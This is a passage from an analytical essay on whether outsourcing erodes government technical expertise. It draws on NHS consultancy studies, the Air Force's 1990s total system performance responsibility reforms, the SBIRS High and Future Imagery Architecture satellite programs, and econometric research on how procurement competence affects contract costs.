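In the second case, the agency can recover only by hiring from outside. If it hired enough experts to add 0.05 to K every year, K would pass 0.9 in ten years. NASA Force is an attempt at this kind of hiring, but people who stay for only two years will take their expertise with them unless they teach others first.

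The results depend heavily on d. If d is 0.2, K falls to 0.29 in ten years but needs only nine more to get back to 0.9. If d is 0.05, K falls only to 0.68 in ten years but needs another 23 to get back to 0.9. Faster loss comes with faster recovery because the model uses d for both forgetting and learning. But a real agency might lose its best people in a year and take twenty years to replace them.

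### Does hiring consultants lead to hiring more consultants?

In the model, the agency chooses h once and never changes it. But an agency that knows less may struggle with the work it still does itself and outsource more of it, which would make K fall faster. The debate over management consultants is largely about whether this happens.

The best-known argument that outsourcing wears down the buyer's expertise is Mazzucato and Collington's *The Big Con* (2023). According to Radanović's review (*Book review*, 2024), they ask what happens to an organization's brain when somebody else does the work it would have learned from, and answer that relying too much on consultants disables governments and threatens democracy. They do not want to ban consultants. In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, they wrote that consultants should advise openly from the sidelines, and that governments should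 not put them in charge and pay them regardless of the results.

A 2002 account by Ernst and Kieser, which Sturdy and colleagues drew on, suggests why managers who use consultants might keep hiring them. Managers hire consultants to feel in control of an uncertain situation. The feeling fades soon after the consultants leave, new questions come up, and the managers hire consultants again. They rarely find out whether the advice was good, because advice is hard to evaluate even after a client has followed it.

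The consultants' trade association in Britain, however, claimed that clients could expect £6 back for every £1 they spent on fees, according to Policy & Politics' *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (2018). If that were true, it would make sense for hospitals to keep hiring consultants.

Researchers tested this on English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the country's hospitals. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants and would have gained about £7 million at the advertised rate. Instead, they found that higher spending went with lower efficiency. Warwick Business School put the average loss at £10,600 per trust a year on top of the fees. That is tiny for a hospital, and a minority of trusts became more efficient. The consultants also had no significant effect on patient experience scores, according to the University of Bristol's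 *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*.

Sturdy and colleagues then asked whether spending on consultants led to more spending. They used accounts from 2009/10 to 2012/13 for 120 to 128 acute care trusts. A trust that spent £100,000 more than a similar trust in one year tended to spend £52,000 to £59,000 more in the next. The researchers called this "demand inflation" and compared it to addiction.

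The numbers better fit a weaker claim, that the spending can become an expensive habit but does not keep growing. If each extra £100,000 leads to less than £60,000 the next year, the extra spending shrinks each year. Even if the first purchase did cause the later ones, a single extra £100,000 would lead to roughly £110,000 to £140,000 of further spending in total.

Trusts may hire consultants repeatedly for reasons other than habit. Sturdy and colleagues took account of size, location, teaching status and several other differences between trusts, but their comparison did not remove every lasting difference. A trust with a difficult building project might hire consultants every year until it was finished, and in the data it would look the same as a trust that could not stop hiring them. The researchers checked whether inefficient trusts were more likely to spend heavily on consultants afterwards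 and found no significant effect, but they acknowledged that they had not proved causation.

National spending on consultants seems to have risen and then fallen. It grew from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014, but the University of Bristol's *A consultancy habit* put it at just over £300 million in 2018–19. These figures may not cover the same organizations, but a spokesman for NHS Improvement, which oversaw the trusts, also said in South West Farmer's *Management consultants leading NHS inefficiencies, study says* that the trusts had cut their spending on consultants since 2013. Even if hospitals had a habit of hiring consultants, it seems they could cut back under pressure.

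Kirkpatrick and colleagues made the most direct test of hollowing out, using data from 125 hospitals over six years. If consultants replace managers, hospitals that spend more on consultants should end up with fewer managers. The researchers found no sign of this. Hospitals with more managers used more consultants, perhaps because managers hire the consultants and can use their advice to gain influence over doctors.

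The researchers also found, less reassuringly, that hospitals used fewer consultants when a larger share of their managers did similar work themselves, such as planning projects and managing change. If in-house planners reduce the need for consultants, a hospital that lost its planners would probably buy more advice. This gives some support to half of the vicious circle, but not to the other half, in which buying advice makes a hospital lose its planners. The researchers counted managers but did not test what they knew, so managers might have become worse at planning even if a hospital kept them all.

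Civil Service World's *Just about managing*, a review of a history by the management consultant Antonio Weiss, complained that the few academics who had studied consultants had taken a simplistic view. It also said that public bodies tend to hire consultants only after making the key decisions about policy and method. If so, consultants have less power over policy than their opponents fear. But this does not answer Mazzucato and Collington's point about learning, because officials who make a decision and leave others to carry it out may never learn why it worked or failed.

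The hospital studies give reason to doubt that hospitals got their money's worth from consultants, and weaker reason to think that hiring consultants once leads to hiring them again. I would not conclude from these studies that consultants hollow out governments in general.

### Which came first?

Expertise may also disappear before outsourcing begins. A government that pays its engineers badly, freezes hiring or cuts budgets will lose some of them, and may then hire contractors because nobody is left to do the work. Someone who studied the government later would find many contractors and few experts, whether the outsourcing or the loss of expertise came first.

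In 2025, nearly 4,000 people, a fifth of NASA's civil servants, left through two programs that gave them paid leave before they resigned. NASA then relied more on contractors, according to SAN. Isaacman's directive partly supports a link between the staff cuts and the contracting, since he wrote that managers had turned to contractors because they feared exceeding "artificial" limits on the number of civil servants. A manager who may not hire engineers can still pay a company to supply them.

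The 2024 committee thought both causes contributed. It found that NASA's budget was often too small for its missions and that this had eroded the workforce, and it warned separately about service contracts. The Bell Report had also recommended remedies for both causes, which according to Acquisition Talk included more challenging work for government laboratories as well as higher salaries and looser civil service rules. A 1966 review, Project Hindsight, rated the laboratories comparable to industry, so they may have been in better condition than Bell feared.

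A buyer can also do badly while it still has its experts. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, studied five federal cases and found that program, contracting and budget offices each had their own rules and habits. He thought these differences could pull a purchase in different directions, a problem that more engineers would not fix.

Outsourcing can also make a loss permanent even if it did not cause it. Suppose a fifth of an agency's experts leave because of a budget cut, so K drops from 1 to 0.8. In the first version of the model, K returns to 0.9 in seven years if the agency still does all its own work. If the agency outsources the departed experts' work, h also falls to 0.8, and K stays at 0.8 permanently. Researchers who looked only at which came first would attribute the loss to the budget cut, although the agency would have recovered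 without the contract.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare offices that face the same pay rules and hiring freeze but outsource different amounts of work. If the offices that outsource more lose more expertise, outsourcing is probably causing some of the loss. If they all decline at the same rate, the pay rules and the freeze are the more likely cause. Weak offices may already outsource more, so the comparison would be fairest if something unrelated to skill, such as a law, had decided which offices had to outsource. Researchers would also need a better measure of expertise than the number of staff, such as how many known faults engineers can find in an old design.

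It would also help to ask people who leave why they quit. Bringing design work back into the agency might keep engineers who leave because their job has turned into contract management, but probably not those who leave over pay.

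## What happened when the Pentagon handed whole systems to contractors?

In the 1990s the US Air Force cut the staff who bought its weapons while making contractors responsible for whole satellites and missiles. Some of the satellites then ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Investigators concluded that the government could no longer manage its own space programs. But they also found low bids, unrealistic budgets and many new requirements, so it is hard to tell how much of the delays and overruns came from lost expertise.

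### How Schriever bought satellites

General Bernard Schriever took charge of the Air Force's new missile and space organization in September 1954. Thomas Taverney, a former vice commander of Air Force Space Command, wrote in SpaceNews that under Schriever, government program managers had the final say over the whole system and had to answer for it if the parts did not work together.

A satellite system includes the satellite, the ground stations that control it and the equipment its users carry, and different companies often build these parts. If the satellite sends an image every ten seconds but the ground station can process only one every fifteen, the system fails, even though both companies may have done what their contracts required. Finding such mismatches before launch is part of systems engineering, which divides a system's requirements among its parts and checks that the parts will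 work together.

Schriever's officers did some of this work themselves and hired a company, Ramo-Wooldridge (later part of TRW), to make sure the parts fitted together. In 1960 many TRW employees moved to the new Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center whose specialists studied each part in depth. Other contractors helped with budgets and reports. The Air Force therefore bought much of its expertise for the early space program, as Kelman thought an agency could, but bought it separately from the satellites.

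The arrangement lasted more than 30 years. After the Cold War, the Air Force began to give integration to a prime contractor, usually the company building the spacecraft. Larger contractors absorbed independent integrators such as TRW through mergers. Government staff oversaw the work until reformers argued that it was wasteful to pay officials to check what the contractor was already doing. Each step made some sense given the one before, and the Bell Report had predicted that a government would lose control of its programs in this way.

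Taverney wrote to oppose new budget cuts, and he did not discuss any program that went badly under Schriever's rules. His account may therefore make the old arrangement look better than it was.

### Total system performance responsibility

Under total system performance responsibility, or TSPR, a program office stated what the finished system had to do but left out most instructions about how to build it, including many military specifications. According to the National Academies, the defense industry had campaigned against these specifications, claiming that they added 20 to 30 percent to costs. One prime contractor took responsibility for making the whole system work, with little government involvement in the design. The program office tracked the contractor's data and rewarded or penalized the company for its results.

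Air Force leaders described this as a move from "oversight" to "insight", the terms NASA later used for Starliner. Under insight, a government engineer who thinks a software test is too short can raise a concern, but the contractor usually decides.

Insight can still work if the government has the right to see the important data and employs people who understand it. Gary Kyle, a former Air Force contracting executive, told the National Academies workshop that TSPR could succeed if the contract defined insight properly. But many officials took the policy as an order to stay out of the technical work. Colonel Strasser, the B-2 manager, said the Air Force had gone "from oversight, to insight, to out-of-sight".

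Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's most senior acquisition officials, promoted these reforms. She told a Senate subcommittee that the change in philosophy had driven many of the reforms behind $30 billion in savings and avoided costs (Druyun, 1999, *Air Force Acquisition Reform*). An avoided cost is a predicted expense that the Air Force did not have to pay, so the total depends on how accurate the predictions were.

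Druyun's best example was AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that its contractor agreed to deliver, warrant, support and improve. She said that the average price fell from $750,000 to under $400,000 and that the program office needed 39 percent fewer people. Her own table lists higher prices for 1999. The Air Force would pay $512,000 per missile if foreign governments bought 600 that year, and $585,000 if they bought 200. They had ordered 228. The two sets of prices may not cover the same things, but even at $585,000 the saving would be large.

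TSPR might work for AMRAAM and fail for a satellite because the Air Force can test missiles after it buys them. It planned to buy about 200 of these missiles a year, so it could fire a few to see whether they hit their targets and hold the contractor to the warranty if they missed. It buys only a handful of satellites of one design, puts the first one to work, and cannot send a mechanic to repair it. If that satellite failed, a warranty might return some of the money, but commanders would still be without the satellite. This makes it more important for the government to judge the design and the tests before launch, but TSPR reduced its role in both.

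### Fewer and younger officials

By Druyun's count, the Air Force's acquisition and support workforce had shrunk by 34 percent since 1989, and planned cuts would bring the reduction to 44 percent by 2003. One of her reforms aimed to halve the size of program offices, and the average office had already lost at least 35 percent of its staff.

The National Academies' summary of her testimony adds that the office for the F-117, a stealth aircraft, went from 242 people to 20 under TSPR. The new program offices kept responsibility for requirements, direction, budgeting, contracting, product acceptance and security. Engineering was not on the list, although deciding whether to accept a stealth aircraft seems to require it. But the F-117 had been flying for years, so its office had fewer design decisions to judge than one developing a new satellite.

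According to the same summary, the Air Force also cut its core systems engineering functions from 20 to 10. Druyun's written statement, however, gives the numbers as 21 and 10, and they refer to the kinds of work the Air Force would assign to federally funded research centers, not to the work of its own program offices.

For space programs this was probably the more serious cut, because so much of the government's expertise was in those centers. Their funding had fallen 32 percent since 1991, and Congress had just reduced it again. Druyun told the senators that the Air Force had no engineers of its own to fill the gaps in space programs, and that it couldn't use ordinary companies because they lacked the centers' breadth of expertise and had conflicts of interest. Although she was a leading champion of TSPR, she thought it needed a capable buyer. She warned that if Congress kept cutting government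 staff, research centers and advisory contractors all at once, the Air Force could not manage its programs effectively.

The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) has the most detailed figures on space staff. A panel led by A. Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta who had also run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, wrote it jointly with the Air Force's scientific advisers. In 1992 the Air Force's space acquisition center in Los Angeles was authorized to employ 1,428 officers in engineering and management. By 2003 that number had fallen 40 percent, to 856.

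The officers were also much less experienced. The number of lieutenants, the most junior rank, rose from 76 to 315, a 314 percent increase that the Defense Science Board panel mistakenly reported as 414 percent. Lieutenants went from one officer in 19 to more than one in three, and the number of positions above them fell by 60 percent. Most of the lieutenants worked in program management, where an officer two years out of college might have to question a company engineer with 25 years' experience.

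Young's panel thought many of the missing people had left because they had lost the authority to do their jobs well. In July 2005 Young went further and said the government's systems engineering had "atrophied to basically zero", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Space Acquisitions* (2006). That was not literally true, since the Aerospace Corporation still employed engineers who worked for the government. But General Brian Arnold, who ran the Los Angeles center, had also admitted in testimony that acquisition reform had depleted the center's systems engineering over about a generation, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Space Acquisition Policies and Processes* (2004).

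TSPR and the staff cuts seem to have encouraged each other. Air Force leaders used the policy to justify smaller program offices, and Druyun presented reform as a way to cope with cuts Congress had imposed. The Air Force would probably have lost many of these people even without TSPR, because defense budgets were falling. But with more of its own staff in charge of the designs, it would have had a stronger reason to protect its remaining engineers.

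### SBIRS High

Young's panel called the Space-Based Infrared System High, or SBIRS High, "a case study for how not to execute a space program". The system was meant to replace an older generation of missile-warning satellites, and the Air Force originally planned to start launching it in 2002.

The Defense Science Board panel reproduced a history of the program's cost estimates from a study by the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton:

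| Stage | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1996 estimate | 3.2 |
| President's budget for 1997 | 2.6 |
| "Most probable cost" | 2.4 |
| Contractor's bid | 1.6 |
| Contract award | 2.1 |
| Estimates of October 2001 and March 2002 | 5.1 to 6.2 |

Even without better engineers, the government could tell that $1.6 billion was a low bid, because it was half the 1996 estimate. Officials signed a contract for $2.1 billion, which was still below every estimate except the contractor's. But nobody in 1996 came close to predicting the eventual cost, and some of that error may have come from not understanding how hard the satellites would be to build.

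Requirements were another problem. SBIRS High had 18 key performance parameters, which are requirements so important that the program has to meet them. Young's panel thought that more than four or five would leave a manager too little room to make trade-offs. If a sensor turns out to be too heavy, for example, a manager might want to accept a slightly slower warning in return for a lighter sensor, but with 18 fixed requirements, every possible compromise may violate one of them.

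The list of requirements grew because satellite use spread in the 1990s from a few senior leaders to commanders and troops in the field, and each new group added its own. Officials who wanted to start a program welcomed these groups because they added political support. Somebody then had to work out what each request would cost and refuse the ones that cost too much.

The panel considered managing requirements an inherently governmental function, but TSPR had given much of that job to the contractor. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), drew on the Pentagon's own studies to explain what went wrong. The contractors understood the requirements less well and were in a weaker position to negotiate them, so program managers had to cope with growing demands without extra money. A company would understandably hesitate to refuse a general who might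 help decide its next contract.

The contractor also planned its software tests too optimistically, which was a major reason the program had to be restructured. By then, SBIRS High had gone through four government managers and four industry managers, who had replanned its funding four times. Young's panel judged the restructured program good enough to continue, but wanted experts to review the earlier engineering and testing for other faults. In mid-2005 GAO reported that the cost had more than doubled and was still rising.

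### Future Imagery Architecture

In September 1999 the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates American spy satellites, hired Boeing to lead the Future Imagery Architecture, or FIA. This was a planned new generation of satellites, some carrying optical cameras and others radar. Boeing (1999) said it had won a very hard-fought competition with a team that included Hughes, Raytheon, Kodak and Harris.

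Boeing won the FIA contract over Lockheed Martin, which had led the work on classified imaging satellites for more than 40 years. According to Aviation Week's *1999*, Boeing had offered twice the performance at half the cost. A buyer given such an offer needs to know whether the bidder has found a better design or misunderstood the problem. Price and past performance could not settle this for FIA, because Boeing was cheaper but Lockheed Martin had far more experience.

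*Death of a spy satellite program* (Physics Today, 2007) excerpts a New York Times account of Boeing's spy satellite project. By May 2002, Boeing was still sending reassuring reports to Washington, although important parts of the design looked increasingly unworkable. A review panel found that the project was far behind schedule and would probably cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than its $5 billion budget, but still recommended going ahead.

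Young's panel looked at FIA later that year and found it underfunded, technically flawed and impossible to carry out as planned. The plan for testing the satellites was so poor that it put the mission at risk. The panel explained that a program manager works within four limits: the requirements, the budget, the schedule and the size of satellite the rocket can lift. A manager who runs into trouble needs slack in at least one of them. An experienced manager with no slack will usually let the schedule slip. One who is inexperienced, or who has to meet a fixed date, may skip tests or accept doubtful parts instead, and each small risk adds to the chance that the satellite will fail in orbit. The panel thought FIA fitted this second pattern.

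A special office gave the director of central intelligence his own assessments of FIA, and the Defense Science Board panel thought this office interfered so much that it weakened the program manager. FIA's problem was therefore not simply a lack of overseers, and adding more does little good if they take authority away from the person who has to fix the program.

Like the earlier reviewers, Young's panel thought FIA could continue, but it wanted a larger budget, major changes to the program and schedule, and a review of past engineering and tests. But in September 2005 the government gave up on Boeing's optical satellites. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, moved the work to Lockheed Martin, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Satellite Shift Snubs Boeing*. Skilled reviewers had seen three years earlier that the program was in serious trouble, but they were too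 hopeful about saving it.

FIA was classified, and public accounts of its cost differ. GlobalSecurity's *Future Imagery Architecture* puts spending from 1999 to 2005 at over $10 billion, including $4 billion or $5 billion in overruns. A December 2007 article in Lincoln Daily News said Boeing had exceeded its budget by as much as $3 billion.

### Testing the explanation

Young's panel gave five reasons for the cost growth and delays in military space programs. Managers had put cost ahead of mission success, budgets were unrealistic, and requirements grew without control. The government had lost much of its ability to manage programs, and some contractors had abandoned proven practices. The panel attributed the government's lost ability only "in part" to the reforms of the 1990s. It also blamed many of the badly designed contracts on the events of that decade, which included not only TSPR but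 also falling budgets and a general push to take more risk.

Space programs had run over budget long before TSPR. At the 2005 House hearing, Representative John Spratt objected that the problem was not new, citing Milstar, an older communications satellite program. GAO found that most military satellite programs of the past several decades had cost more and taken longer than planned. The Pentagon had spent two decades on lower-orbiting satellites for missile defense without launching one. So TSPR cannot be the original cause of the overruns, though it may have made them worse.

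There is some evidence that satellites got worse. The Defense Science Board panel cited a study by Steve Pavlica and William Tosney of the Aerospace Corporation, who found that National Reconnaissance Office satellites developed after 1995 had significantly more mission-critical failures than earlier ones. But budgets, the industry and attitudes to risk were also changing in those years, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of TSPR. A better test would compare programs from the same years with and without TSPR, which the panel did not do.

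Low bids and budgets, rather than lost expertise, were the main reason programs cost more than planned. The Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office set budgets that programs had an even chance of exceeding. Young's panel estimated that a winning bid typically had only about a 20 percent chance of being enough. In its example, a program needs $5 billion to have an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, but would get $3.75 billion at even odds and $2.5 billion if officials simply adopted the bid. In that last case, the program could cost twice its budget even if everyone did the work competently.

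The panel found that most programs began with predictable cost growth of 50 to 100 percent. Growth in that range would have raised the $2.1 billion contract for SBIRS High to between $3.2 billion and $4.2 billion. The later estimates were $5.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so the low starting price might explain from a quarter to 70 percent of the growth. This calculation is rough because the range comes from other programs. The remaining growth is large, and new requirements and poor management could explain it.

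Officials had strong reasons to accept low estimates even when they knew the estimates were too low. Robert Levin of GAO told the House Armed Services Committee about a program manager whose project had started with unproven technology. Levin had asked the manager whether the official cost and schedule estimates scared him, since he would have to answer for them. The manager replied, in effect, that he had to get the money now and would deal with accountability later, so more expertise would not have changed his mind.

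It might have helped other officials, though. Some of the people GAO interviewed said program managers often could not tell what was behind a contractor's proposal, and were sometimes too inexperienced to stand up to contractors who were mismanaging the work. Young's panel suggested lowering a bidder's technical score if the bidder badly underestimated the cost of a part, since that would be a sign that the bidder did not understand the part. An agency can do that only if it has good cost estimators of its own.

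Lost expertise and lost authority were both to blame for growing requirements. On another program, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellites, the panel found that the budget rose between May 2000 and November 2001 by $0.36 billion for the original requirements and by $0.72 billion for new ones, so new requirements caused two-thirds of the increase. The panel thought that systems engineers should have told the users what each addition would cost, and that a senior official should have had the power to reject it. Without such an official, the engineers could only have warned about the cost. The panel did not claim that the additions were unjustified.

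Lost expertise seems to explain poor testing better than it explains the other problems. Young's panel spotted the flaws in FIA's test plan within a few months, but the government had signed the contract three years earlier. The country still had people who could judge the plan, but the program needed them at the start.

Boeing's inexperience made the government's weakness more dangerous. TSPR relies on the contractor knowing how to build the system, but Boeing had not led work like FIA in the previous 40 years. A government that keeps hiring newcomers needs more expertise of its own, and the panel found that existing contractors had recently lost more than 90 percent of space competitions, partly because newcomers could be more optimistic about the difficulties.

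On some programs, government and contractor staff recognized problems but did not report them to the senior leaders who could act on them, because they believed those leaders did not want to know. The Defense Science Board panel wanted severe penalties for hiding problems. Officials told GAO that programs have a reason to suppress bad news because they must compete for money every year.

Program managers stayed for about two years on average, in programs that could last a decade or more. This turnover came from the military's practice of rotating officers, not from outsourcing, but it made the loss of other staff more harmful because new managers rely on colleagues who know the program's history.

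In the late 1990s the military lost three large rockets carrying national security satellites. General Lance Lord, the head of Air Force Space Command, told the House Armed Services Committee that "we did not lose the recipe" but had stopped paying attention to it. The Air Force went back to its older methods, and by July 2005 it had made more than 40 successful launches in a row. It recovered quickly because people still knew what to do. That knowledge was probably easier to keep for rockets, which the military launched several times a year, than for a new kind of satellite that it might develop once in a generation.

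The radar half of FIA is harder to explain by lost expertise alone. Boeing kept that work, and the National Reconnaissance Office later praised its performance, according to the Lexington Institute's *NRO Lauds Boeing Performance On Radar Spysat*. The same agency and contractor had very different results with the two kinds of satellite. The optical satellites may have been a harder problem, or the government may have managed the radar work better after its troubles with the optical ones.

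Jeffrey Lewis, who writes about arms control, thought FIA had so many problems that its failure was "probably overdetermined". In Arms Control Wonk's *FIA Autopsy* (2007), he said that if he had to choose one cause, it would be requirements that were unrealistic for the money, technology and expertise available. If he was right, a more expert buyer could not have saved the program as Boeing proposed it, but might have seen in 1999 that the proposal was unrealistic and asked for something simpler.

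Young's panel had some reason to emphasize the loss of government engineers. Two of its members were executives of the Aerospace Corporation, which supplies the government with engineers, and the panel recommended making full use of organizations like it. Yet the panel listed lost expertise as only one of five causes. GAO, which had no such stake, put more weight on the Pentagon's habit of starting more programs than it could afford. That habit also worsened the shortage of experts by spreading them over too many programs. But GAO relied partly on the panel's report, so its criticism of TSPR is not fully independent evidence.

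The Air Force had turned away from TSPR by the time the panel's report came out, and General Arnold told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was making the government responsible for total system performance again. He was also ending fixed-price contracts for most development work. The Air Force could change its contracts fairly quickly, but rebuilding the workforce would take many years.

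Negroponte had a quicker remedy for FIA's optical satellites because Lockheed Martin was still available six years after the government had rejected it. The government was lucky, because Young's panel had warned that when an experienced contractor loses a competition, the government usually loses access to the knowledge of the company's engineers.

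## Does in-house expertise measurably improve what governments get?

SBIRS High and Future Imagery Architecture had too many other problems to be used to measure the harm from a shortage of government experts. Economists have tried to measure the value of a capable buyer by comparing large numbers of more ordinary contracts.

The case against outsourcing core work is that expertise gets a government better results, that outsourcing reduces this expertise, and that the loss lasts. There is fairly good evidence that capable officials get better results, much less that outsourcing makes officials less capable, and almost none about how long the loss lasts.

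### Why the best offices can look like the worst

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2018), Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues studied all service and construction contracts worth more than $25,000 that US federal agencies awarded from 2010 to 2015. They used a survey of federal employees to measure each office's competence, combining how well colleagues cooperated, what incentives they had and how skilled they were.

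According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were the most competent agencies, and the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were the least competent. Yet in a simple comparison, the two most competent agencies' contracts had worse delays and cost overruns, probably because more competent offices handle more complex contracts. A contract for a new scientific instrument is more likely to run late than one for cleaning a clinic, however good the buyer is.

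The researchers got around this problem by using employee deaths. Suppose two offices handle similar contracts, and a senior employee in one of them dies. The death probably has nothing to do with how difficult the contracts are, so if that office then becomes less competent and its contracts start to run late, the lost competence is a plausible cause.

With this method, competence had a strong positive effect. The researchers estimated that raising every office to the level of the one at the 90th percentile, NASA's Glenn Research Center, would cut the average overrun by $102,619 per contract and the average delay by 54 days. Overruns would fall by about $13.5 billion in total. *Cost Overrun and Procurement Competence in Sweden* (Spagnolo 2020), written by one of the researchers, reports the results in terms of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much offices differ from the average.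 An office one standard deviation more competent had 23 percent fewer delays, 29 percent lower overruns and half as many renegotiations.

This is some of the best evidence that a buyer's competence matters, but it depends on a death affecting contracts only by changing the office's competence as the survey measures it, which is hard to check. A death might also delay contracts by leaving a post empty for months or distracting grieving colleagues. The $13.5 billion figure is less certain than the basic finding because one death changes an office only a little, and the figure depends on much larger improvements working in the same way.

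Overruns and renegotiations are also imperfect measures of what governments get. An overrun is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the agreed price, so an office that agrees to a very high price may have no overrun. Spagnolo noted that some renegotiations are useful, such as those that respond to events nobody could have foreseen.

It is also unclear how far these results support the engineers who want the government to own the technical baseline. Differences in cooperation mattered more than differences in skills or incentives, which fits Kelman's view that agencies need good managers at least as well as it fits the view that they need more engineers. The deaths of relatively young, highly paid white-collar employees had the largest effect, and the deaths of older employees had less. If long experience were the main thing an office could lose, the deaths of older employees should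 have had more effect.

### Busy officials and Russian prices

An office may also do badly because its staff are overworked. Warren (2014) studied federal contracting officers whose workload rose when colleagues retired. He found that the extra work raised both contract costs and the risk of renegotiation, according to *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024).

Warren's result is evidence for having enough officials, not necessarily expert ones. A contracting officer with 60 contracts may miss a badly written clause that she would have caught with 30, and hiring a second officer of ordinary ability might solve the problem. An agency that loses experienced staff usually ends up with both fewer people and less knowledge, so researchers find it hard to separate the two effects.

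Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi studied Russian public purchases of standard goods. They attributed nearly 40 percent of the variation in quality-adjusted prices to the officials who made the purchases and the organizations they worked for. Spagnolo reported that individual officials and their organizations each accounted for about half of that share.

A purchasing office can affect the price of even printer paper, even though anyone can compare prices and competition should keep them down. It can drive suppliers away, for example by demanding a lot of paperwork or making contracts costly to fulfill. Best and colleagues model purchasing this way, with fewer bidders leading to higher prices. Avoiding this takes skill at running a purchase, which an official can have without knowing how paper is made.

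Spagnolo cited research suggesting that more competence and less bureaucracy in purchasing could save up to 2 percent of a country's GDP each year. He also described research on the competence of public buyers as still in its infancy, which is a reason for caution about an estimate for a whole economy.

### What a mile of road costs

American highways offer a closer test of what happens when an agency has few experts, because every state buys similar work. State transportation departments plan the roads, invite bids and oversee the private companies that build them. Liscow and colleagues studied road resurfacing, the largest category of state highway spending. They selected five projects that began in 2018 or 2019 from each state, 250 in all. Resurfacing one mile of a single lane cost $368,000 on average. Projects cost about twice as much in South Carolina as in neighboring Georgia.

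The researchers also surveyed 123 state officials and 211 contractors about how the departments buy roadwork. They asked both groups to imagine resurfacing five miles of a flat two-lane road. Then they compared the answers with real costs, adjusted for each project's length and complexity, local wages, population density and weather.

The researchers tested 79 survey answers in this way. Even if none had a real connection with cost, about eight would appear significant at the 10 percent level by chance, so the researchers used a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Several answers about the department's own capacity passed this test, but most answers failed it, including all those about corruption and transparency.

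| Difference between states | Difference in cost per lane-mile | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Highway staff per resident, one standard deviation higher | 16% lower | Weak; passes only at the 15 percent level |
| Belief that consultants raise costs, one standard deviation stronger | 19% higher | Passes the stricter test |
| More useful information for bidders, such as plans and unit costs, one standard deviation higher | 17% lower | Passes the stricter test |
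| Blame on administrative processes for delays, one standard deviation higher | 14% higher | Passes the stricter test |
| Staff quality rated neutral instead of moderately high | 29% higher | Fails the stricter test |

The staffing figure comes from census employment data, so it does not depend on opinion, but it is imprecise. A 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from costs about 31 percent lower to about 4 percent higher.

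Liscow (2026) gave a larger figure in the July 2026 slides *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, with costs 26 percent lower for one more employee per 1,000 residents. This is the same estimate applied to a larger staffing increase. The average state had 0.92 highway employees per 1,000 residents, so adding one would more than double its staff. The 26 percent figure is a logarithmic approximation, and the exact figure is nearer 23 percent.

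The 19 percent figure for consultants calls for even more caution because it compares states by what people believed about consultants' effect on costs. The researchers asked how using consultants affected costs, with answers ranging from a large reduction to a large increase. They also asked how often departments used consultants to draw up plans, but do not describe a significant result for that question.

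Consultants' fees cannot explain the 19 percent, because the researchers counted only what the state paid the construction company. Officials and contractors explained it differently, saying that consultants often know too little about the department and draw up poor plans. If a plan does not say how much damaged pavement a contractor must remove, bidders raise their prices to cover the risk. The contractor may also have to renegotiate the contract through a change order once work begins. Costs were about $25,000 per lane-mile higher for each additional change order that respondents expected.

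### Why these are only correlations

Better-staffed states may have cheaper roads for reasons other than staffing. A thinly populated state usually has more miles of road per resident, so it needs more highway staff per resident to maintain them. Its roads may also be cheaper to resurface because there is less traffic to divert. Liscow and colleagues accounted for population density in each project's county, but this may not remove the whole difference.

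Causation could also run the other way. A state that pays too much for its roads may have less money left to hire engineers. Officials who know their roads are expensive may also fault consultants because they are easy to blame.

For 94 projects in 19 states, the researchers could also compare costs with the department's estimate before bidding. When they controlled for the estimate, the link between staffing and cost disappeared. They thought this removed part of staffing's real effect, because a good department can lower the estimate itself by planning well. That is reasonable, but the result would look the same if some states had roads that were cheaper to resurface and their engineers' estimates reflected this.

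About 13.5 percent of officials and 3 percent of contractors answered the survey, and in 12 states only one official did. People unhappy with their department may have been more likely to reply. The cost data also do not include how long the new surface lasted, so a department that bought a thin layer of asphalt could look better than one that bought a durable road.

### What a good engineer is worth in California

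To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers compared engineers within the same California department. Their 2024 analysis covered 139 engineers who dealt with contractors during construction. Most had only five to ten resurfacing projects in the data, so one unlucky project could make a good engineer look bad. After correcting for this noise, the researchers estimated that replacing an engineer at the 95th percentile of cost with a median one would save 5.2 percent, or about $220,000, on an average project.

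Liscow, Slattery and Nober later changed this analysis substantially in their November 2025 slides, *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*. They included bridges and other highway work, and distinguished the head of the whole project from the head of construction. They measured an engineer's quality by whether the engineer earned more or less than others with the same job title in the same year. California's pay scales are rigid, and engineers move up them through experience and good performance.

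Projects whose head scored one standard deviation higher on this measure cost about 11 percent less per mile. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of quality was associated with a 14 percent reduction, or $384,000 on the median project. Better construction heads had smaller overruns, but this lowered total cost by less than 1 percent, and their quality was not significantly related to total cost.

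A construction head has to work with a plan and contract that others have prepared, while the project head can make the plan clearer and encourage more companies to bid. If the results are right, a government's ability to specify work before anyone bids is worth much more on these projects than its ability to supervise the work afterwards.

Pay is a rough measure of quality, though, because it partly reflects how long someone has worked for the department. Experienced engineers don't seem to get easier projects, which would have exaggerated their benefit. Managers told the researchers they did not want inexperienced people on complex projects, and the data showed experienced engineers on larger ones. This would make the benefit of good engineers look smaller than it is, so the true figure could be greater than 11 percent.

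The California data also offer some support for Kettl's claim that buyers need more skill in imperfect markets. The benefit of a good project head was larger where fewer than 10 percent of potential bidders took part. But the difference was only just significant at the 10 percent level, and two other measures of competition showed no significant difference.

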